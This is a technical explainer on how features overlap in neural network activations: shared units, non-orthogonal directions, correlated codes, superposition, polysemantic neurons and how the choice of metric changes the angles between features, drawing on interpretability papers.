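# Overlapping and non-orthogonal features in neural network activations

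## What it means for features to overlap

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which later layers use. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In the simplest case, each number would have its own meaning. For example, the seventeenth might be large when the picture contains a dog, and the eighteenth when it contains a wheel. Trained networks are seldom that simple. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which gave the field much of its present vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed that some numbers do correspond to a clean property of the input, but that this seems to be rare in large language models.

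Researchers therefore describe activations in terms of properties that are each spread over many numbers. Two such properties can overlap by using the same numbers, by shifting the activation vector in partly the same direction, or by tending to occur in the same inputs. These kinds of overlap are distinct, but it is easy to mistake one for evidence of another.

### Activations as sums of directions

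A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. A layer with n units has an n-dimensional activation space, and each input maps to one point in it. In some layers, a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues call units neurons only in such layers, because the nonlinearity makes the coordinate axes special. Nothing makes the axes special in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Rotating that whole space and adjusting the weights on either side to match would produce entirely different units but leave the model's behavior unchanged.

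A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The usual model gives feature i a direction dᵢ, a vector with one weight for each unit, and on each input a strength zᵢ. The activation vector x is then approximately a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ = Dz

The matrix D, whose columns are the feature directions, is the dictionary, and the list z is the code of that input. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists names that other fields use for the entries of z, such as sources, factors of variation, latent variables and concepts. It also gives an example of the sum. When an image model's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball were added together, the result was close to its vector for a picture of both. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically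 significant for activations but not for raw pixels.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space, so an activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak version covers only some.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis has known counterexamples. The weak version is so permissive that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, doubt it should be called a hypothesis. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows that how well a linear probe can read a board game's state depends on how the features are defined. Researchers trained a small language model on move sequences from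 Othello, then used linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the units, to predict the board from the model's activations. Probes that classified stones as "black" or "white" were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

The term "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input" and "any property a human can understand", but tentatively favoured "any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that changing the feature in the activations must change the model's behaviour accordingly. The geometry described below is the same under any of these definitions.

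### Shared units, oblique directions, correlated codes

The dot product of two vectors u and v multiplies their weights unit by unit and adds the results: u · v = u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones and −1 for opposite ones. Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that this value depends on the coordinates used to compute it. Researchers usually use the network's own units as coordinates.

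Two features share a unit when both have a non-zero weight on it. Their directions are oblique when the cosine of the angle between them is not zero. Their codes are correlated when their strengths rise and fall together across inputs. The dictionary D determines the first two properties, while the third depends on the codes z and the inputs used.

An example with four units is enough to distinguish the two geometric properties. Its directions are a = (1,1,0,0), b = (1,−1,0,0), c = (1,0,1,0) and e = (0,0,1,1).

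| Pair | Shared units | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | first and second | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| a and c | first | 1 | 1/2 |
| a and e | none | 0 | 0 |

Features a and b use exactly the same units but are perpendicular, while a and c share only one unit and are 60 degrees apart. So one pair of features can share more units than another and still be closer to perpendicular.

Oblique directions must share a unit, because their dot product can be non-zero only if both features have a non-zero weight on the same unit. Directions that share units can still be orthogonal, as a and b are, because the terms of their dot product can cancel. Cancellation requires at least one negative weight. If all weights are zero or positive, each shared unit adds a positive amount to the dot product, so two directions are oblique exactly when they share a unit. A method that permits only non-negative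 weights can therefore never return a pair like a and b.

The difference matters when measuring a feature's strength from the activations. If a has strength 3 and b has strength 2, the activation vector is (5,1,0,0). Its dot product with a is 6, and dividing by a's squared length of 2 gives the correct strength, 3. If c replaces b at the same strength, the vector becomes (5,3,2,0) and the same procedure gives 4, which is too high by 1 because c also contributes to the dot product. This effect of one active feature on the measurement of another is called interference. Here c interferes with a because the two are not orthogonal, even though they share only one unit, while b shares two units with a but does not interfere because it is orthogonal to a.

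Whether two features share units also depends on the choice of axes, while the angle between them does not. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees places a and b each along a single unit of its own, and they remain perpendicular. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) do the reverse. They start with two features on two neurons and rotate by 45 degrees, after which both neurons respond to both features, with no information lost and no angle changed. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this the trivial way for a representation to be spread over units. Finding shared units therefore seems informative about a layer of neurons but reveals very little about a residual stream.

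Features can be more or less oblique, so a claim that they are oblique should say by how much. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, takes each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averages the results. A score of zero means that all the directions are mutually perpendicular; the set a, b, c scores 1/2. Directions drawn at random typically have cosines of around 1 over the square root of the number of units, or about 0.016 for 4,096 units. They meet the strict definition of oblique, but for many purposes they behave as if they were perpendicular.

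Features can have oblique directions without having correlated strengths (codes). In a minimal example from Shi and colleagues, a single unit stores two independent on/off features, one adding 1 and the other subtracting 1. Their directions have a cosine of −1, which is as far from orthogonal as possible.

Correlated features can still have perpendicular directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, as those of the months do. When the layer was very narrow, the learned directions formed a circle that mirrored the correlations. When it had twelve units, the directions became perpendicular, although the correlations had not changed. Correlation in the data can therefore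 shape the angles between directions, but one cannot infer either from the other.

Overlapping directions and correlated strengths are hard to tell apart because recorded activations show only the product Dz. For example, suppose a layer has two units whose activities have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1. Each unit could be a feature, with the two features correlated. The features could also be the directions (1,1) and (0,1), which are 45 degrees apart, with uncorrelated strengths of variance 1. Both possibilities give the same variances and covariance, so a method that uses only these statistics can't distinguish them.

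Perfect correlation is worse still, because if a and b always occurred together at equal strength, every activation vector would be a multiple of (1,0,0,0), and the pair would look like a single feature with its own unit. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out more generally that no method can disentangle two features that occur on exactly the same inputs.

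### How many directions, and how many to a feature

The interference between a and c can be avoided by measuring a's feature with the vector r = (1/3, 2/3, −1/3, 0). The dot product of r is 1 with a, 0 with c, and exactly 3 with (5,3,2,0). A feature's write direction, the vector it adds to the activations, can therefore differ from its read direction, the vector that best measures it. A vector that removes the interference exists whenever the feature directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence is a much weaker requirement than orthogonality, which is why *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the two as separate properties.

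A dictionary is complete when it has n linearly independent directions in a space of n dimensions. Every activation vector then has exactly one code, whether the directions are perpendicular or oblique. An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so some of its features must share units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two neurons. At least one pair of features must also be oblique, but Shi and colleagues note that not every feature has to be oblique to another. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

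In an overcomplete dictionary, different combinations of features can produce the same activation vector. With the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the vector (1,1) could be the first two features together or the third alone. The usual solution is to assume sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. Peng and colleagues state that this works if at most k features are ever active and no combination of up to 2k directions cancels out or comes close to doing so. The three directions here meet the condition for k = 1, since any two of them are independent, and (1,1) must then be the third feature. They fail it for k = 2 because (1,0) + (0,1) − (1,1) = 0, so (1,1) is again ambiguous.

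Sparsity makes it possible in principle to recover the features from the activations, but a weighted sum of the activations may not be enough. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that features are represented linearly and that they can be accessed linearly. Shi and colleagues' pair of features in one unit satisfies only the first claim. When both features are rare, a ReLU recovers each of them almost perfectly, but the best linear readout leaves half of the variance unexplained no matter how rare they are.

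Some features also need more than one direction. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. If Monday is at the top and the other days are spaced evenly around, the vertical axis alone gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. Lee and colleagues count such circles as counterexamples to the strong linear hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, regard them as compatible with linearity, arguing that a linear feature may occupy a subspace of several dimensions. The disagreement is mostly about whether "linear" was supposed to mean "one-dimensional". The angle between the axes used to describe such a subspace has no meaning for overlap, since another pair of axes would describe the same plane equally well. Overlap is instead a relation between whole subspaces, which can be orthogonal or oblique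 to each other. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in the first is perpendicular to every direction in the second.

### What it takes for a description to be faithful

Researchers judge the fidelity of a recovered dictionary in four ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. Reconstruction measures how close Dz is to x, either directly or by how well the model performs with Dz in place of x. Recovery of known features measures how well the returned directions and strengths match the true ones, which requires data whose true features the researchers built in themselves. Reproducibility measures how well dictionaries agree across separate runs that differ, for instance, only in their random starting point. Intervention tests measure how well the effect of adding or removing a feature's direction on the network's output matches what the feature's supposed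 meaning predicts.

Features can overlap by sharing units, by having non-orthogonal directions, or by having correlated codes. The overlap can be between single directions or between groups of directions. Which of these kinds of overlap do trained networks show, and which methods can find them?

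## Neurons that serve several features

Shared neurons are the most direct kind of overlap to look for, because a researcher only has to identify which neurons take part in which features. There are two broad views of what this search should find. In the partition view, each neuron belongs to exactly one group and each group has its own job, so a researcher could study one group and ignore the rest. In the overlapping view, a neuron can belong to many groups, so its activity is ambiguous unless other neurons are also examined.

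### Dividing a network into groups

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured how well image classifiers divide into separate groups of neurons. They treated each network as a graph whose nodes were neurons. An edge joined every two connected neurons in adjacent layers, weighted by the absolute value of their connection. In convolutional networks, the nodes were channels, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image. A spectral clustering algorithm then gave each neuron 12 coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, and sorted neurons with similar coordinates into 12 groups.

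The quality of the division is its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. The volume vol(Xᵢ) is the total weight of the edges at each neuron, summed over the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. A low n-cut means most connections stay inside their group. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary.

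For example, suppose neurons p and q in one layer connect to r and s in the next. The edges p–r and q–s have weight 3, while p–s and q–r have weight 1. If the groups are {p, r} and {q, s}, each group has a volume of 8, and the edges between the groups have a total weight of 2. The n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 1/2, and those edges carry a quarter of the total connection weight.

Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copies show how much of the clustering comes just from having a few large weights and many small ones. Some networks had been trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or with pruning, which here removed 90% of the connections.

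| Network | n-cut | Untrained | Shuffled (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.2–10.4 | 10.17 |
| Same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 10.2–10.4 | 9.25 |
| VGG on small photographs (CIFAR-10), with dropout | 8.84 | 8.45–8.63 | 8.28 |
| Same, with dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 8.45–8.63 | 7.98 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 7.80 | no comparison | 8.21 |

Most of the trained networks were more clusterable than the untrained ones, but the unpruned VGGs on CIFAR-10 were not. The results also depended on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues split each fully connected network into two groups instead of 12, none was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

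Pruning lowers the n-cut even when a network has learned nothing. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, which the networks could not learn, pruning reduced the n-cut from about 10.3 to 9.3, but shuffled copies had the same n-cut. Networks that memorised a smaller random dataset had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, at least when trained without dropout, so some clustering does seem to come from learning.

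The effect is modest, though. Even at an n-cut of 8.35, about 70% of a typical group's connection weight crosses its boundary, so the groups are hardly separate modules. For 12 equal groups chosen at random in a uniformly connected network, the figure would be about 92%. The groups also didn't seem to correspond to kinds of input. Filan and colleagues expected a network trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines to divide more cleanly than one trained on either alone, but its n-cut of 7.96 was between those for digits (8.88) and lines (7.36).

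The method could not have shown that groups overlap, because it assigns each neuron to exactly one group. Suppose we add a neuron t to the small example above and connect it to both p and q with weight 3. The n-cut is then about 0.75 whichever group t joins. The algorithm will list t in one group, and that list won't show that t is equally connected to the other. The method also uses only the weights, so it can't detect two features that activate the same neurons.

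### When the neuron basis matters

Asking which features a neuron serves makes sense only if the neuron is more than an arbitrary axis. A nonlinearity such as ReLU can give the neuron's axis special status. ReLU turns both (1,−1) and (1,−3) into (1,0). If the network first rotates the two vectors by 45 degrees, ReLU produces (1.41,0) and (2.83,0). No linear map applied after ReLU can reproduce the rotation's effect, because it would have to send (1,0) to two different points. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that the only invertible linear maps before ReLU whose effect a linear map after it can reproduce are those that reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors.

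That makes the neuron axes special for computation, but doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful to people. One test of meaning, Network Dissection, compares the places where a unit is most active in a set of images with the regions people have labelled as showing a particular concept, such as a colour, texture or object. It counts the unit as interpretable if their overlap is more than 4% of the total area they cover, a fairly lenient threshold. Its inventors found that fewer units passed in one layer of the image classifier AlexNet as they rotated the axes away from the neurons.

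Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduced interpretability in an ordinary ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows the output of each block of layers, but not in a version trained without that ReLU. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased the number of interpretable units.

This is good evidence that the nonlinearity aligns features with neurons, but the pattern is not fully consistent. The two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so rotation had fewer to remove. When Godfrey and colleagues looked inside the blocks instead of at their outputs, interpretability tended to rise with rotation.

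Decision trees can also test whether neurons are special, without relying on human labels. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) trained trees to predict an image's class from the 8,192 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network. The trees are called "oblique" because each branching point tests a weighted sum of neurons instead of a single one, and the term has nothing to do with the angles between features. A penalty on the weights pushed the trees to use few neurons. They then multiplied the activations by a dense orthogonal matrix, which mixes all the neurons together without losing information, and trained the trees again.

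| Input to the tree | Penalty | Coordinates used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 1 | 1,366 | 7.91% |
| Rotated | 1 | 8,192 | 7.91% |
| Original neurons | 33 | 408 | 9.56% |
| Rotated | 45 | 335 | 11.34% |

To reach the same accuracy, the tree needed a sixth of the original neurons but all of the rotated coordinates. A stronger penalty produced a sparse tree on the rotated data, but that tree made more errors. Hada and colleagues used only one rotation, and the two sparse trees differ slightly in size, but the contrast is large enough that this layer's neuron axes are clearly not arbitrary.

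The neurons that the tree selected also affected the network's own classifications. Hada and colleagues silenced some of them and slightly raised the activations of others, which made VGG16 assign nearly all images to whichever class they chose.

A few neurons can be enough to identify a class even if they also serve other classes, so this result does not support the partition view. Hada and colleagues note that silencing neurons to block one class can affect the classification of others, because the same neuron may appear at several branching points.

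Comparing two networks also suggests that features partly line up with individual neurons but are not confined to them. If each feature had its own neuron and two networks had learned the same features, the networks would differ only in the order and scale of their neurons. Godfrey and colleagues used a connecting layer to join the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another, trained from different random weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale channels, the combined network lost less than about 10% accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. When it could mix channels freely, the combined network lost almost none. Matching neurons one to one therefore recovers much of what the networks have in common, but some of it is spread differently across the neurons in each.

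### Counting neurons shared between languages

Language models provide more direct counts of shared neurons. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, looked for neurons specific to each of 21 languages in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded how often each neuron was active on text in each language, scaled these frequencies to add up to 1, and computed their entropy, which is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. A neuron equally active in two languages and inactive in the rest has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.7, while one equally active in all 21 has an entropy of about 3.0. After excluding neurons that were rarely active, they kept the 1% with the lowest entropy and assigned each one to every language in which it was active often enough.

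Swedish and Danish share 290 of these neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues report this as 76.3% and 74.7% of the two languages' sets, but they list the set sizes as 420 neurons for Swedish and 431 for Danish, which would make the shares 69% and 67%. The same discrepancy affects Dutch and Afrikaans, which share 250 neurons. Either way, the overlap is far greater than chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons of this type each, so the top 1% is about 4,600 neurons. Two random sets of 420 and 431 drawn from those would share about 39 neurons.

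The counts depend heavily on the threshold, so a figure such as "290 shared neurons" can't be interpreted without it. When Gurgurov and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 1%, the Swedish set grew from 420 neurons to 3,089 and the Danish set from 431 to 3,344.

The average amount of sharing is much more stable. At 1%, the sizes of the 21 sets add up to 10,074, or about 2.2 languages per selected neuron. At 5%, they add up to 54,855, or about 2.4 languages for each of some 22,900 neurons. These averages suggest that sharing is not just a product of one cutoff, though they do not determine the overlap of any particular pair.

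Both averages probably understate the amount of sharing in the whole model, because the method selects neurons that are active in few languages. A neuron that is equally active in all 21 languages is shared as widely as possible, but the method excludes it because its entropy is high.

The selected neurons affect the model's behaviour. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 simple questions in one language while silencing that language's neurons and adding to the activity of another's. The model answered in the second language 42% of the time with the top 1% of neurons and 55% with the top 5%. The 1% threshold therefore leaves out neurons that help determine the language of the answer.

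A neuron shared by Swedish and Danish may not serve two features. The languages have many words and spellings in common, and a neuron that detects one of these would appear in the sets of neurons for both languages while representing a single property. The same could be true of a neuron for "Scandinavian text". Overlap between sets is evidence that a neuron serves several features only if the labels used to define the sets match the features that the network represents. The overlap in Llama-3.1 gives reason to doubt that they do, because related languages shared many neurons, while languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese and Hindi, shared few with those in the Latin script.

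### Scoring directions against single neurons

If neurons respond to mixtures of features, some other directions in activation space should be easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tested this with an automatic score in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). For each direction, they found the five images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with it, then measured how similar those images were to one another. A direction whose top five images are all horses scores higher than one whose top five are a mix of horses and cars.

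Klindt and colleagues measured similarity with a separate image network designed to approximate human perception. They checked this measure against the choices of people who saw images that strongly activated a neuron and then picked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The measure agreed with people's choices reasonably well in the early layers of a ResNet50 but not in later ones, so most of the analysis concerns one early layer with 256 neurons.

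Klindt and colleagues obtained the alternative directions mainly by k-means clustering, which sorts activation vectors into clusters and takes the centre of each as a direction. These directions scored higher than the neurons and than directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. The advantage remained when the clustering used only the less interpretable half of the neurons or only the more interpretable half. They also tried adding the activities of two neurons. Most of the sums were harder to interpret than the more interpretable neuron of the pair, but a fair number were easier.

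Untrained networks also showed a gap between neurons and clusters, so learned features can't explain all of it. Part of the gap may come from the method, because a cluster centre is a direction that similar activation vectors share, and even a random network gives similar images similar activations. The result shows that neurons are not the most interpretable directions in this layer, but it is weak evidence about how training arranges features.

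Klindt and colleagues interpret their findings as consistent with superposition, but clusterings with 128, 256 and 512 directions scored about equally well. If 128 directions in a 256-dimensional space already outperform neurons, the advantage does not depend on having more features than dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons, since a network that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features. But a polysemantic neuron does not imply superposition, because neurons can become polysemantic in at least three other ways.

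The simplest explanation for a neuron that serves several features is that the features are orthogonal but do not line up with the neurons. For example, the directions (1,1,0,0) and (1,−1,0,0) use the same two neurons without interfering. This explanation is most plausible where no nonlinearity favours the neuron axes, as in the ResNet-50 that Godfrey and colleagues trained without its final ReLU. It is less plausible for the layer of VGG16 that Hada and colleagues studied, because rotating that layer made its classes harder to identify from a few coordinates.

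A neuron could also represent different properties by different levels of activity. Suppose that its activity x is 1 for a cat, 2 for a car and 0 for anything else. The next layer can detect cars with ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 for a car and 0 otherwise. It can detect cats with ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise. The neuron is polysemantic, but "cat" and "car" are not two directions, so the angle between them is undefined.

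Finally, a group of neurons may represent classes with a binary code. Three neurons that are each either on or off can label eight classes. Each neuron is on for four of these classes, which need not have anything in common, so no neuron has a meaning of its own. The network also doesn't represent an input as a sum of class directions. If one class has the code (1,0,0) and another has (0,1,0), their sum (1,1,0) stands for an unrelated third class, not for both together.

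Superposition is more specific than any of these alternatives because it requires activations to be sums of feature directions, with more directions than dimensions. Listing what makes a neuron fire cannot establish either point. To do that, researchers have to estimate the directions and the angles between them.

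## Whether the angle between two features is a fact about the network

The angle between two features depends on the choice of inner product, a rule for combining two vectors into one number. Two directions that are 60 degrees apart under the dot product can be perpendicular under another inner product. Some claims about non-orthogonal features hold under every inner product. Whether the others are facts about the network depends on whether anything in the network gives a reason to prefer one inner product.

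### Turning 60 degrees into 90

Suppose a layer with two units has the features f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (1/2, √3/2). Both have length 1 and their dot product is 1/2, so they are 60 degrees apart.

Every inner product on this space has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀGv, where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector v a positive squared length, vᵀGv. Choosing G means choosing a metric, and the dot product is the case where G is the identity matrix. The cosine of the angle between u and v is uᵀGv divided by the product of their lengths under the same G.

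Let F = [f₁ f₂] be the matrix with the two features as its columns, and let the metric be G = (FFᵀ)⁻¹, whose rows are (1, −0.577) and (−0.577, 1.667). Under this metric, f₁ᵀGf₁ = 1, f₂ᵀGf₂ = 1 and f₁ᵀGf₂ = 0, so the two features are perpendicular and have length 1. This result does not depend on the original angle of 60 degrees, because Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹F is the identity matrix whenever F is square and its columns are linearly independent.

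Changing the metric has the same effect on angles as stretching the space. If G = AᵀA, then uᵀGv is the ordinary dot product of Au and Av. Stretching the activations by A need not change what the network computes, because the next layer can replace its weights W with WA⁻¹. Cain made this change in two trained image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, the outputs changed by about 0.00002 at most, which is rounding error, while the cosine between two images' activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network, the cosine changed by 0.05 on average. Cain measured cosines between whole activation vectors, but feature directions stretch in the same way.

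### What no metric can remove

A third feature, f₃ = (−1/2, √3/2), equals f₂ − f₁. Under the metric that made f₁ and f₂ perpendicular, f₃ is 135 degrees from f₁ and 45 degrees from f₂.

No other metric makes all three features perpendicular. If f₃ were perpendicular to both f₁ and f₂, then ⟨f₃, f₃⟩ = ⟨f₃, f₂⟩ − ⟨f₃, f₁⟩ = 0, so a non-zero vector would have length zero, which no inner product allows. The same argument rules out any other non-zero third vector in the plane, since each is a weighted sum of f₁ and f₂. If F contains all three features, (FFᵀ)⁻¹ is 2/3 times the identity matrix. This metric is the dot product multiplied by 2/3, so it leaves the original angles unchanged.

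Claims of non-orthogonality based on counting therefore hold under any metric, because a network that represents more features than it has dimensions must have some oblique features. If the features are linearly independent, whether two of them are oblique depends on the metric as well as the features. Yao and colleagues classify other common measurements by the same test. The number of dimensions that a set of features spans and the dimension of the overlap between two subspaces stay the same under any invertible linear map, while cosines and the angles between subspaces stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

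Having more features than dimensions guarantees that some pair is not perpendicular, but every pair can still be nearly perpendicular. By the Welch bound, at least one pair among m directions in n dimensions has a cosine of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))) in absolute value. This holds in every metric, because stretched directions are still m directions in n dimensions. The bound is 1/2 for three features in a plane, but only about 0.014 for 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions. Some pair must have a larger cosine than that if the features are crowded into a small subspace.

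### Read directions and write directions

A network can measure non-orthogonal features without interference by using read directions that differ from the feature directions. For f₁ and f₂, the read directions are the rows of F⁻¹, r₁ = (1, −0.577) and r₂ = (0, 1.155). The vector r₁ has a dot product of 1 with f₁ and 0 with f₂, and r₂ has a dot product of 0 with f₁ and 1 with f₂.

These read directions are also Gf₁ and Gf₂, so reading f₁ with r₁ is the same calculation as taking the inner product with f₁ under G. The two features can be described as oblique with separate read directions, or as perpendicular in the metric G, and the network's behaviour is the same either way.

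Stretching the space by A turns a write direction d into Ad and a read direction r into A⁻ᵀr, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose, and leaves their dot product unchanged. How strongly one feature disturbs the reading of another, r₁·f₂, therefore doesn't depend on the metric, although the angle between f₁ and f₂ does. The angle between a read direction and a write direction also depends on the metric, even though both are lists of n numbers. Yao and colleagues warn that researchers often make this kind of comparison between a probe's weights, which form a read direction, and a steering vector, which they add to activations to change the model's behaviour.

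A feature's two directions need not even resemble each other. Proposition 9 of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* concerns m features with strengths between −1 and 1, of which at most k are active at once. For any tolerances ε and δ between 0 and 1, a layer with on the order of k² log m units can have write directions aᵢ and read directions bᵢ with these properties:

- every reading is within ε of the true strength;
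- the cosine between a feature's own write and read directions is, ignoring its sign, below roughly δ;
- any two write directions have a cosine above roughly 1 − δ, and so do any two read directions.

The proof starts from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two more, a* and b*. It sets the write directions to aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and the read directions to bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*, with λ = √(1/δ − 1). If the starting vectors were exactly perpendicular, bᵢ·aᵢ would be 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ would be 0, so every reading would be perfect. Yet for δ = 0.01, which makes λ about 9.95, any two write directions would be only about 8 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.99), and each feature's read direction would be more than 89 degrees from its write direction. The write directions are close together because they share the large component λa*, which does not affect the readings because every read direction is perpendicular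 to it. With more features than units, the starting vectors are only nearly perpendicular, which causes the error ε.

The vectors in this example have a length of 10, and Proposition 11 shows that such arrangements need long vectors. If no read or write vector is longer than γ, then

cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) ≥ (1 − ε)/γ²

cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) ≤ εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

and the second bound also applies to pairs of read directions. When γ = 1 and ε approaches zero, each feature's two directions coincide and different features become perpendicular. The guarantee weakens quickly, however. With perfect readings and vectors only 10% longer (γ = 1.1), the second bound still allows a cosine of 0.56.

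There is reason to expect trained networks to avoid the extreme case, since a read vector of length 10 can amplify noise in the activations tenfold, and training methods that penalise large weights discourage long vectors. But length also depends on the metric, so Proposition 11 does not single out a metric. In the two-feature example, the read vectors have length 1.155 under the dot product. After the stretch that makes f₁ and f₂ perpendicular, every read and write vector has length 1.

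The distinction has a practical use in sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary. The rows of the encoder act as read directions, and the columns of the decoder are write directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that researchers need not decide whether the encoder or the decoder holds a feature's "true" direction. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, added a training penalty on the dot product between one feature's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. This penalty still allows the decoder directions to be non-orthogonal. They intended it to make features easier to combine and were unsure whether it did, but it greatly reduced the number of features that the autoencoder never used.

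### Estimating a metric from data

Researchers who want to compare directions by angle still have to choose a metric. The best-known proposal applies to the last step of a language model, where a word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Here λ is the activation vector for the text so far, and γ is the word's output vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training depends only on these products. Stretching the output vectors and applying the inverse transpose of that stretch to the activation vectors leaves every probability unchanged, so training cannot determine which inner product to use for measuring angles.

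"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a causal inner product as one under which every pair of causally separable concepts is perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed in both ways at once.

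Finding this inner product directly would require knowing the directions of as many separable concepts as there are dimensions. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, a word's value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any concept separable from it. For example, knowing that a random word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption does not cover running text, where French passages might happen to be mostly about men. If the assumption holds, the covariance matrix of the output vectors can replace FFᵀ, which gives G = Cov(γ)⁻¹. It still does not determine the relative lengths of the concepts, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for fixing them.

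They tested this metric on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to be related concepts, such as different verb forms or pairs of languages. They also used the metric to convert a concept's read direction into a write direction. Adding the male-to-female write direction to the model's activations for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", but did not affect the choice between "King" and "king".

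The intervention is better evidence for the metric than the near-perpendicular pairs are, because even unrelated random directions are nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional activation space. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticises this work and a follow-up on hierarchies of concepts, reporting that the orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives another explanation for the hierarchical patterns, deriving them from how often words appear near one another, without assuming that concepts are exactly orthogonal.

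*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats a near-zero causal inner product as a sign that two concepts are separable, but the definition guarantees only that separable concepts have a causal inner product of zero. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes the general point that perpendicular directions prevent cross-talk when features are read out with an inner product. Concepts with perpendicular directions can still be logically related, dependent in the data or causally dependent inside the model.

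The causal inner product is an instance of whitening, a linear map that removes correlations from data and gives it unit variance in every direction. Cain proposes whitening a layer's activations as one way to choose a metric. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the resulting metric is G = Σ⁻¹.

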